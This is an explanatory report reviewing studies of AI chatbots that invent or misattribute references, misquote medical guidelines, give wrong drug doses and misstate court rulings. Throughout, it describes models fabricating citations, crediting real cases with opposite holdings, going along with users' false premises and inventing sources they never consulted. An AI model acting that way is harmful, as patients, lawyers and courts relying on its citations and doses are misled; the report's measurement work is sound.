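Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined, and it fabricated 13.0% of the time. Opus 4.8 therefore looks better than Sonnet 4.5 when fabrications are counted as a share of all requests, but worse when they are counted as a share of references given. Users can use the share of requests to estimate how often a request will end in an invented source. The fabrication rate in this report is the share of references given, which is the better guide to how far users can trust a reference they already have.

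The share of answers that contain a fabricated reference can be much higher than the share of references that are fabricated. In the neurocritical care study, DeepSeek-V3 fabricated only 8% of its references, but the topic-by-topic results show that six of its ten answers contained at least one fabricated reference. A doctor who asks for a reading list would care about the share of answers.

Excluding responses shrinks the denominator of a fabrication rate, and readers can easily miss this. Xu and colleagues left out responses that their software could not read, including more than half of those from one ByteDance model. A good report states how many questions the tester asked, how many the model declined, how many references were unreadable or impossible to confirm or rule out, and how many of the rest were invented.

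### Why ten references are not ten independent tests

References in the same answer share a topic and a model run, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Grok-4 invented none of its ten references on raised pressure in the skull, but nine of ten on monitoring the injured brain. Ten references from one answer therefore carry less information than ten from separate answers.

GPT-5.3 fabricated 27 of its 100 references. If these were independent, the usual 95% interval would be:

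0.27 ± 1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73 / 100), or about 18% to 36%

To allow for the grouping, statisticians divide the number of references by a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of references per answer and ρ is the correlation between references in the same answer. If m is 10 and we assume ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 100 references give about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 10% to 44%.

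The assumed correlation is reasonable. A standard estimate from the study's topic-by-topic counts puts the correlation at about 0.2 for GPT-5.3, 0.34 for Grok-4 and roughly zero for DeepSeek-V3. Treating each of GPT-5.3's ten answers as a single observation, which requires no assumed correlation, also gives an interval of about 10% to 44%.

Seifi and Seyfi made a similar adjustment when they compared models. Grok-4's fabrication rate was 1.85 times GPT-5.3's, with a 95% interval of 0.95 to 3.59 when the references were grouped by answer. That interval includes 1, so the two models could be equally prone to fabrication. If all 200 references had been independent, the interval would have been about 1.27 to 2.70, and Grok-4 would have looked clearly worse. The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and each of the other two models was still clear after the adjustment.

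Because of this correlation, asking more questions helps a tester more than requesting more references per answer. With ten answers of ten references each and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of references is 27. Doubling the references per answer raises it only to 30, while doubling the number of questions raises it to 54.

Each question is still worth repeating, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Seifi and Seyfi ran each topic once per model, so their results don't show whether Grok-4 does consistently badly on brain monitoring or had one bad run. Naser ran each prompt three times, and references that a model gave in only one run matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that recurred.

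Repeating the same questions can't replace asking a wide range of them, though. Topaz and colleagues collected 24,518 responses, of which 55.4% were fabricated. If the responses had been independent, the margin of error would have been about 0.6 percentage points. But they came from only 69 passages, and when Topaz and colleagues allowed for this, the margin was about eight times as large, giving an interval from 50.2% to 60.5%.

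### Why published rates differ so much

In all four tests below, researchers asked models for academic references, and the models answered from memory except in half of Xu and colleagues' runs. The tests differ in almost every other way.

| Test | What the prompt asked for | What counted as fabricated | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seifi and Seyfi | Exactly ten recent articles per topic | Two experts could not find it | 8% to 50% (3 models) |
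| Topaz and colleagues | One missing reference in a biomedical passage | Title in none of four indexes | 10.2% to 98.4% (26 models) |
| Xu and colleagues | Exactly 10, 20 or 30 computer-science references | No title match above 90% | 14.2% to 94.9% (13 models) |
| Naser | At least eight papers per topic | Combined match on title, authors and year below 80 out of 100 | 11.4% to 56.8% (10 models) |

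The rates differ partly because the tests used different models. The 98.4% rate is for Ministral 3B, a very small model that Naser did not test. Naser also left out the largest models and those specialised for reasoning. None of the four tests covers the leading models at the end of 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. Rates also vary by subject. In Xu and colleagues' test, the average ran from 28.8% in computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries.

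The matching rule can matter just as much. Xu and colleagues' test and Naser's have two models in common. Naser also reports rates under a looser rule, with a cut-off of 65 instead of 80.

| Model | Xu and colleagues | Naser, cut-off 80 | Naser, cut-off 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 33.5% | 11.8% |

Under the looser rule, Llama's rate falls by about two-thirds, and Llama moves ahead of DeepSeek. The looser rule probably gives a more accurate fabrication rate. References scoring between 65 and 79 made up 58.3% of those Naser counted as hallucinated, and when a second model with web search checked 75 references in that range, it classified 71 as real. Naser's headline figures therefore include many real papers with garbled details, and are more comparable to Seifi and Seyfi's 55.0% for any error than to their 28.3% for fabrication.

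Even a reference that passes an existence check may be mostly wrong. Topaz and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier about equally often, in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses. But Opus 4.6 got every detail right in 54.6% of responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 19.9%, mainly because Sonnet 4.5 invented co-authors.

### Benchmarks for institutional documents

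*HalluHard* comes closest to a benchmark for institutional references. It has 250 questions based on medical guidelines, including NICE's, and 250 on legal cases. Models must cite a source for each factual claim, and the scoring covers both the source and the content. However, Fan and colleagues report source errors and content errors separately only for research questions. For guidelines they give a single combined rate, so readers can't tell how often a model invented a guideline and how often it misreported a real one. A model can also answer a guideline question by citing a journal article, so the rate isn't limited to institutional documents.

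Benchmarks for statutes are more developed, because a statute book is a nearly complete list of provisions. The Thai, Colombian and Saudi tests all score citations to specific legal provisions. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) instead tests how well AI systems verify American legal citations written by someone else. *Curbside Chatbots* covers named regulators and guideline bodies, but it counts mentions without judging whether they are correct.

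No published benchmark appears to check citations of guidelines and regulators' notices for whether each cited document exists, is current, contains the stated advice and carries the stated force.

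## What tests have found on medical guidance and doses

The medical studies each measure one or two kinds of error. Together, they suggest that chatbots with web search invent medical sources much less often than those without it, but still misreport real guidelines and overstate weak recommendations. Chatbots commonly give wrong doses on difficult questions, but almost nothing is known about how often they attribute those doses to a named institution.

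### Invented documents

*Trust, truth and transparency* (Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy, 2026) is the surgical study that the Royal College of Surgeons of England publicised. The researchers asked nine chatbots six questions that patients often ask, such as what the risks of gallbladder removal are. On 20 August 2025 they asked each chatbot every question twice, once on its own and once with "Please provide references" added. They then checked the 1,249 references in the 108 answers.

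Grok 3 had the highest rate of hallucinated references, at 34%, followed by DeepSeek's DeepThink mode at 25%, DeepSeek R1 at 10% and ChatGPT-5 at 1.9%. The other five products had none: ChatGPT-5 Think, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and two versions of Perplexity, an AI search engine. Sidhu and colleagues counted both nonexistent and irrelevant references as hallucinated, so the true fabrication rates may be somewhat lower.

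The two highest rates come from only six answers each, with 29 references from Grok 3 and 28 from DeepThink. Even if those references were independent, Grok 3's rate would have a margin of error of about ±17 percentage points. Across all nine chatbots, the published averages imply roughly 20 hallucinated references, or less than 2% of the total. That share is low in large part because Perplexity's Research mode supplied about 460 references, none of them fake. Someone deciding how far to trust a particular chatbot can't learn much from either the 34% or the 2%.

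Some of the fake references included made-up web addresses at institutions such as the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that publishes advice for patients. Sidhu and colleagues didn't report how many, so their study shows that chatbots invent institutional documents but not how often.

The four chatbots that hallucinated references were the same four that gave no references unless asked. The other five usually cited sources unprompted. A likely reason is that those five searched the web before answering and so had real pages to cite, but the study didn't compare the same model with and without search.

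Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, did make that comparison, with questions closer to institutional references. They found 25 papers on ear, nose and throat medicine that had "guideline" in the title and at least 100 citations, then asked three versions of ChatGPT and three of Gemini for papers on guidelines for each topic. All six versions were released in 2024 or 2025, and one version of each chatbot had search turned on. They repeated every question on three consecutive days and checked 1,947 references. Depending on the version and the day, between 1% and 22% of ChatGPT's references were wholly false, and between 0% and 26% of Gemini's.

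Errors in references to real papers were more common. ChatGPT-4.1 with search did best, but only 51% of its references were accurate. Some DOIs were wrong only in the last digit and led to a different paper. Other references included extra authors, whose names seemed to come from other works listed on the same web page. Occasionally a chatbot gave the authors' organisation instead of their names, which could make an ordinary paper look like an institution's own publication.

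The chatbots also often missed the guideline that Pastucha and colleagues had based each question on. ChatGPT-4.1 with search cited it correctly 58.7% of the time, significantly more often than any other version. No version included it on all three days for more than 20% of the topics, so a user who asked again the next day might well have got a different list.

These results only partly support the idea that models are more accurate about well-known documents. Pastucha and colleagues write in their abstract that topics with more citations had fewer errors, but in their analysis of the 25 guidelines, the link was statistically significant only for the oldest version of ChatGPT. All 25 were fairly well known, which would have made any effect harder to detect.

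BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) summarises a study in the journal *BMJ Open*. In February 2025, researchers put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI. None of the chatbots gave a fully accurate list of references. Their reference lists scored an average of 40% for completeness, but an incomplete reference isn't necessarily a fabricated one. The researchers judged half of the answers to be somewhat or highly problematic. They acknowledge that they may have exaggerated the problem by designing the questions to push chatbots toward misinformation. Even so, the chatbots declined to answer only two of the 250 questions.

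Other researchers have found no invented sources. In *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, Gemini's references on cancer surgery were all legitimate and included pages from the Mayo Clinic and Cancer Research UK. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok gave no references in that study. In *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*, the chatbots linked only to real sites, including those of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some of the CDC links no longer worked, and a patient who clicks on a dead link can't easily tell whether the agency removed the page or the page never existed.

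### Real sources that don't support the advice

An answer can agree with a guideline but have poor or missing references. *Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations* found that 82% of ChatGPT's answers on knee injuries and 73% of Gemini's agreed with guidelines from the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. ChatGPT cited no sources, and Gemini's sources did not always support its statements.

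*Multidimensional Evaluation of Guideline-Based Generative Artificial Intelligence Responses in Traditional Chinese*, published in September 2026, found a similar split. The researchers asked three models 17 questions about Ménière's disease, an inner-ear disorder, and compared the answers with an American guideline. Between 94% and 100% of each model's answers were correct, but the models differed significantly in how they quoted the guideline, the quality of their citations and how much advice they added beyond the guideline. Added advice may be medically sound, but if an answer credits it to the guideline, that attribution is fabricated.

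*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) breaks down errors about recent European Society of Cardiology guidelines in more detail. An automated checker flagged 606 claims as contradicting the guidelines, and the researchers reviewed each one by hand.

| What the manual review found | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A true hallucination | 284 | 47% |
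| A mistake by the checker | 235 | 39% |
| A difference between the guideline and another source | 50 | 8% |
| A difference between versions of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

The table covers only flagged claims, so it doesn't show how often the models were wrong. Counting every flagged claim without review would have more than doubled the reported number of hallucinations. A single run of the automated checker caught only 36% to 41% of the real hallucinations, and three runs combined caught 71% to 80%.

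*Med-V1* (2026) examined citations that led to a real article and checked whether the article supported the claim. Failures were far more common when models had been asked to cite by PMID, the number that identifies an article in the PubMed index. A PMID contains nothing from the title or the authors' names, so a model that guesses one will often produce the number of a real article on an unrelated subject, and a check that only confirms the article exists would miss the error.

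Human authors also cite articles that don't support their claims. The same researchers ran an automated check on about 57,000 citations in published clinical guidelines, reviewed the results, and confirmed 32 cases in which the cited article contradicted the guideline. The check may have missed others. Still, both models they tested for citation quality produced fewer supported claims than human experts did.

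### Weak recommendations that sound firm

In their study of GPT-5.2 and European bowel guidelines, Maida and colleagues found the widest gap between content and wording in answers about weak recommendations. The content matched the guideline in 93.3% of those answers, but the wording was suitable in only 33.3%. In a typical failure, the model told a doctor that they "should" or "must" do something the guideline only weakly recommended.

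Similarly, the wording was suitable for 44.4% of the recommendations based on low-quality evidence, compared with 90.2% of those with better support. The subgroup counts differ from the overall total by one answer, which doesn't change the pattern. The reviewers gave one combined mark for strength and evidence, so their scores can't show which the model had misjudged in a particular answer.

The second prompt, which told the model to match its wording to the strength of each recommendation and the evidence behind it, raised the share of suitably worded answers from 74.6% to 94.9%. Hedging everything probably explains little of the gain, because it should have lost the model marks on strong recommendations, and only three of the 59 answers failed. GPT-5.2 therefore seems fairly able to distinguish weak recommendations from strong ones, but seems to have left that distinction out of its ordinary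 answers. The content matched in 57 answers, up from 54, a difference that could be due to chance.

Older models made the same error. *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity* compared six chatbots' answers with guidelines on nerve pain that spreads from the lower back. On one question, all six chatbots turned the guidelines' "could do" into "should do". On another, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft's Copilot weakened "should do" to "could do". Overall, the chatbots matched the guidelines on between 33% and 67% of the questions.

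### Wrong doses

Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, tested eight models on 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them from the online forum Reddit. They used official US drug labels to decide whether each proposed dose was permitted, prohibited or impossible to judge without more information. The models answered between 44.8% and 62.2% of the questions correctly. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 49.6%.

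Models with similar accuracy differed widely in safety. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini were 53.0% and 54.3% accurate, but Qwen approved 14.0% of the prohibited doses and GPT-4o-mini approved 48.2%. In one case, GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. It had compared the total with the general daily maximum of 4,000 mg but did not apply the 1,000 mg limit on a single dose.

The newest model in the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, was only 54.8% accurate but approved just 14.9% of the prohibited doses. When it failed to reject a prohibited dose, it mostly answered that information was missing, which is a safer mistake than approving it. Giving the models the dosing facts from the labels raised accuracy for all eight, but GPT-5.6-terra still reached only 67.0%, so many of the errors must have come from misapplying the dosing facts rather than lacking them.

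For seriously ill patients, there may be no single official dose to check a chatbot's answer against. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots for antibiotic doses for three hypothetical patients with acute kidney injury, two of them on a machine that filters the blood continuously. Six investigators put each case to each chatbot between July and September 2025, almost always in the free version. They compared the chatbots' doses with a consensus they had drawn from the literature beforehand, and with Lexicomp, a drug reference common in hospitals.

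| Chatbot | Agreement with the investigators' consensus | Agreement with Lexicomp | Answers whose sources were real | Average variation in daily dose on repeating a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% | 18 of 18 | 50% |
| Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% | 14 of 14 | 126% |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 63.7% | 15 of 15 | 263% |
| Claude | 69.3% | 27.7% | 5 of 6 | 108% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 41.7% | 14 of 14 | 469% |
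| Gemini | 27.9% | 5.7% | 2 of 3 | 248% |

The fourth column covers only answers that cited sources the investigators could check. ChatGPT cited real sources every time, yet its doses agreed with the consensus only half the time, so confirming that a source exists does little to confirm the dose. Claude's score fell from 69.3% to 27.7% when the investigators switched the standard to Lexicomp.

Some of the errors were dangerous. Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of the antibiotic cefepime a day for a patient who was producing no urine. Too much cefepime can damage the nervous system. Three cases are too few to rank the chatbots reliably, and Hambrick and colleagues present the work as exploratory.

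In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) used the medication lists of 100 real patients at a geriatric hospital to ask four chatbots whether doses should be adjusted for each patient's kidney function. They compared the 1,600 answers with a German dosing database and official product information. For ChatGPT, Copilot and the research assistant Scite, the quality of the answers fell as kidney function fell, so these chatbots tended to do worse for patients more likely to need an adjustment. The correlations were modest, between 0.22 and 0.36 in size, and only eight patients had severely reduced kidney function. The answers date from October 2024, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

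Results are better for general questions about well-documented drugs. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Copilot averaged 92.7% accuracy and Gemini 97.6% against expert fact sheets on 20 cancer drugs, though the questions were not specifically about doses. Checking prescriptions is harder. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, four models checked 60 children's prescriptions, in two languages, for errors in the dose or choice of drug. Their accuracy ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%, and all four were right in both languages on only 23 prescriptions. Asking a second chatbot would therefore often produce a disagreement that a pharmacist would have to settle.

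### Wrong doses credited to a named body

None of these dosing studies reports how often a chatbot gives a wrong dose and credits it to a particular institution. Kousar and colleagues asked for a decision and a short explanation, but not a source. Barbonus and colleagues asked for sources, but combined the quality of the references and the correctness of the dose in one score. Hambrick and colleagues counted wrong doses and invented sources separately, but did not report whether each real source contained the dose it was cited for. They mention one ChatGPT answer that attached a real reference to the wrong statement.

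The paracetamol labels show why this gap matters. The label for Extra Strength Tylenol sets a limit of 3,000 mg a day, below the general maximum of 4,000 mg. A chatbot that gives 4,000 mg as the general maximum is right, but it would be wrong to attribute that figure to the Extra Strength label. A test that checks only the number would score both answers the same.

The closest to a direct measurement is *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built with staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It tests models on questions about official drug labels, with and without the label provided. The models showed substantial gaps in factual accuracy and in declining questions they should not have answered. A wrong answer amounts to a false statement about an official document. But the benchmark's questions are already about drug labels, whereas in ordinary use the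 chatbot selects which institution to name.

### Newer and paid models

Newer versions have often done better than older ones in the same test. In the surgical study, Grok 3 hallucinated 34% of its references, while Grok 4 hallucinated none of about 180. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a review of earlier research, includes an older example in which ChatGPT-4 agreed with Micromedex, a drug reference, on the safety of drugs in kidney disease 81.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for ChatGPT-3.5.

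The Royal College of Surgeons of England suggested that the most reliable information may be available only to paying users. The evidence for this is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's free version in the antibiotic study, gave no hallucinated references in the surgical study. OpenEvidence, which was also free, did best on antibiotic doses, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, so a model that gives real references on common surgical topics can still do badly on difficult dosing questions.

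Search may explain much of the apparent progress. Grok 4 had no hallucinated references in the surgical study but fabricated half of its references in the neurocritical care study, where the testers had turned browsing off. The studies also covered different topics and used different prompts, so search may not explain the whole gap.

Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*, tested free versions of the three models in December 2025 with search off. They asked 20 questions about rosacea, a skin condition, and then asked each model for full citations of the external references it had used. The models had not looked anything up, so an accurate reply would have said that they had used no external references.

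Claude gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions, and only one of its other six answers contained a fabricated reference. ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave references for every question. In each answer with fabrications, 18.2% to 50.0% of ChatGPT's references and 10.0% to 58.3% of DeepSeek's were invented. Uçar and colleagues don't give an overall rate for either model, and one person checked all 298 references. ChatGPT-5.2 is newer than the ChatGPT-5 that had a 1.9% fabrication rate in the surgical study, so newer versions don't necessarily fabricate fewer references when they can't search. Claude gave specific references least often, but its answers also scored lowest for accuracy, at 3.90 out of 5, compared with 4.35 for ChatGPT and 4.40 for DeepSeek.

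More recent tests of medical content are encouraging but small. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, published in November 2026, found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury. Four came from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no such errors. But each chatbot gave only 11 answers, and a model that was wrong a fifth of the time would still have about a one-in-twelve chance of making no errors in 11 answers. *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* found that none of 100 answers from GPT-5.5 and four other models directly contradicted the guidelines, though Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi more often left out important information.

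None of the medical studies described here tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or any Gemini 4 model. These models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know a general fact, and they may differ just as widely when asked about guidelines and doses.

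## What tests have found on court rulings and statutes

Chatbots that search a legal database usually cite real cases but often misstate what those cases decided, which is much the same pattern as in medical tests. Researchers can test language models on case law on a large scale because courts publish their judgments, and databases list which court issued each one, who wrote it and whether a later court overruled it.

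### Questions answered from memory

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues ran the first large test, reported in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024). They sampled 5,000 cases each from the US Supreme Court, the federal appeals courts and the federal district courts, which hold trials. They then put more than 800,000 questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all of which were tested without search and are now obsolete.

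The 14 tasks ranged from naming the court that decided a case to stating its central holding, the point of law it stands for. For nine tasks, the researchers checked the answers against databases. No database listed the answers to the other five, which included the central holding. For those, they asked each question twice, with settings that let the answers vary, and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions. When two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but this test misses any mistake the model makes both times.

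On the nine tasks with reference answers, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. When asked about central holdings, GPT-4 contradicted itself for 60% of Supreme Court cases, 83% of appeals court cases and 77% of district court cases. A contradiction means at least one of the two answers is wrong, so a 60% contradiction rate means at least 30% of individual answers were wrong. The true rate was probably much higher. *Who Checks the Citations?* checked 300 holdings from this dataset by hand and could confirm only 42 as correct.

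The models generally made more errors on cases from lower courts. GPT-4 named the wrong author for 80% of Supreme Court opinions, compared with 95% in the appeals courts and 92% in the district courts. Among Supreme Court cases, most of the models improved sharply only on the most prominent tenth, and all did worst on the oldest and newest. This fits the idea that models recall well-known documents best. It is a problem for self-represented litigants, who usually need the law of a local court.

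Error rates also depended on the prompt. When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a quotation from an appeals court opinion, its error rate was 0.1%, but the rate rose to 63.7% when they included three sample questions and answers in the prompt. The low rate probably reflects refusals, which the study counted as error-free, and the samples may have led the model to answer instead of refusing.

In two separate tasks, the researchers also asked about a judge's dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented, and when the Supreme Court had overruled a case it had never overruled. The table shows how often each model went along with the false premise.

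| False premise | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent in a Supreme Court case | 69.1% | 33.8% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Dissent in an appeals court case | 84.2% | 40.8% | 98.3% | 2.1% |
| Overruling of a Supreme Court case | 53.1% | 82.1% | 100.0% | 2.7% |

GPT-4 was the most accurate model overall, but it accepted the false dissents about twice as often as GPT-3.5. Llama 2's low rates of accepting false premises are misleading because it often rejected them by denying that a real case or judge existed.

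### Commercial research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate the American market for legal research. In 2023 and 2024 they launched chatbots that retrieve documents from their databases before answering. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims on LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The study also tested GPT-4 without search.

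The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't choose questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice, and 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024 and scored the answers by hand.

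The study called an answer correct if it was factually accurate and relevant, and grounded if its key statements cited legal sources that applied and supported them. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect, or if it was correct but cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The study's hallucination rate therefore covers much more than fabricated references.

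| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of all questions as Lexis+ AI, but only because it left so many without a complete answer. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article in the online law and technology journal LLRX.

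Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more room for mistakes. If errors rose in proportion to length, Lexis+ AI's error rate would rise from 17% to about 27% with answers as long as Westlaw's, so length could explain much of the gap between the two. The scoring also involved some judgment. A fourth person rescored 48 answers without seeing the original scores and agreed with them 85.4% of the time.

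Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, while faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the tool had found useful documents. Westlaw's tool generated an answer in which the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on vehicle searches as current law and cited the case that had overruled it.

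Tests found similar errors with statutes and rules. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the judgment that had struck the law down.

The commercial tools handled questions with false premises much better than the older models had. Their accuracy was highest on these questions, and agreeing with a user's mistake contributed to no more than 6% of any tool's hallucinations. But there were only 22 such questions, and the researchers graded them more leniently than the rest, also giving credit when a tool declined to answer and mentioned that it had found no relevant sources. When asked in a separate example for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI still offered a real case that another judge had decided.

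### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool, because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used the wrong product for questions about cases and statutes. The objection was partly fair, because Ask Practical Law AI draws only on guidance articles by the company's own lawyers, which explains many of its incomplete answers. However, the company had advertised those articles as a source of accurate answers in all major areas of practice.

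Thomson Reuters granted access to its Westlaw tool after the first version of the study came out. Magesh and colleagues then added the tool and rechecked every answer they had classed as a hallucination. The recheck barely changed the earlier results, and the Westlaw tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

LexisNexis later said it had promised that its linked citations were free of hallucinations, "not perfection." That promise is defensible only if "hallucination" means a link to a document that does not exist. The company also released a new version after the test. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the results because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products.

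Magesh and colleagues also made the questions deliberately difficult, to test the vendors' suggestion that retrieval had eliminated hallucinations. They state that their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail on lawyers' everyday questions.

### A real case cited for the opposite of its holding

One of Westlaw's errors shows why checking that a case exists is not enough. In *Robers v. United States*, a man had obtained mortgages by fraud. The banks took the houses that secured the loans and later sold them for less than he owed. Federal law required him to repay the banks' losses, minus the value of "any part of the property" that they got back. The Supreme Court held that taking the houses did not count as getting the property back, because the property the banks had lost was money.

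Westlaw's tool gave the opposite answer, that a lender who receives the collateral has received part of the loan money back, and cited *Robers* as having established this.

Suppose a bank lends $200,000, takes a house worth $150,000 and later sells it for $120,000. The fraudster would owe $50,000 under the false version of the rule and $80,000 under the Court's actual rule.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
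| Is there a case called *Robers v. United States*? | Yes |
| Does its citation, 572 U.S. 639, lead to that case? | Yes |
| Did the Supreme Court decide it? | Yes |
| Does the phrase "any part" appear in the opinion? | Yes |
| Did the Court hold what the answer claims? | No, page 642 states the opposite |

A test of whether the case exists covers only the first two rows, so the citation passes. It would also pass a search for the quoted words. Only someone who reads the opinion will discover that the holding is invented.

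*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) also concludes that the result of an automatic check against a database of citations from court decisions can't serve as a hallucination rate. If the database is nearly complete, flagged citations are usually fabricated, but the check misses many other errors. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) instead offers a benchmark that tests individual claims against recent appeals court rulings.

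### Newer models and tools

Newer models invent fewer cases than the models of 2023, but progress has not been steady. *Who Checks the Citations?* tested eight models, each the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025, on 92 drafting tasks. It checked more than 8,000 case citations and counted those that matched no real case or paired one case's name with another's citation. The rate of these errors fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At GPT-5.1's rate, a document with 15 citations would contain one bad citation on average.

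Citing obscure cases doesn't explain the rise, because GPT-4o cited less famous cases than GPT-3.5 but made far fewer errors. The tasks imitated court filings that had contained fabricated citations, so they may have been harder than ordinary drafting. The count excludes real cases cited for the wrong point, so none of these rates would include an error like the one about *Robers*.

Recalling the right case from memory is harder than naming a real one. Chen described legal problems from real judgments to 21 models and asked for the citations the court had used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 6.8 out of 100, and SaulLM-54B, a model trained specially on legal text, scored 3.8. When the models failed on this and similar tasks, nearly all of them named a specific case at least 94% of the time instead of abstaining. A real and relevant case counted as a miss if the court had not cited it,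 so this figure is not a fabrication rate.

Telling models not to guess affected some much more than others. When Chen tested this instruction on three small models, the share of failures that named a specific case fell from 100% to 62.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only to 98.3% for Mistral 7B.

Products that search do much better. *VLAIR* (2025), a study by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, put 200 American legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, in July 2025. Practising lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

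The specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. For the quality of their sources, the specialist tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT on average. On a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, the four products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers got 69%. Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. Graders could give partial credit and also marked down incomplete answers, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that a fifth of the answers contained invented law. Vals AI did not report a fabrication rate.

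The choice of products probably makes the industry look better than it is. Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Neither Lexis+ AI nor Westlaw's tool appears in the results. At least one participant was also a customer of Vals AI. The questions specified which jurisdiction's law to search, which removed one common source of error.

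The best legal research products were therefore about 80% accurate on realistic questions in mid-2025. There appears to be no comparable public test of the current LexisNexis and Westlaw tools or late-2026 models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so today's accuracy could be considerably higher.

### Errors that survive a lawyer's checking

All of these tests measure the output of a model or tool, but a lawyer who reads the cited case may notice a mistake and remove it. The closest evidence on finished work comes from a randomised trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, in which law students completed six legal assignments with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources; with o1-preview, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI; or without AI.

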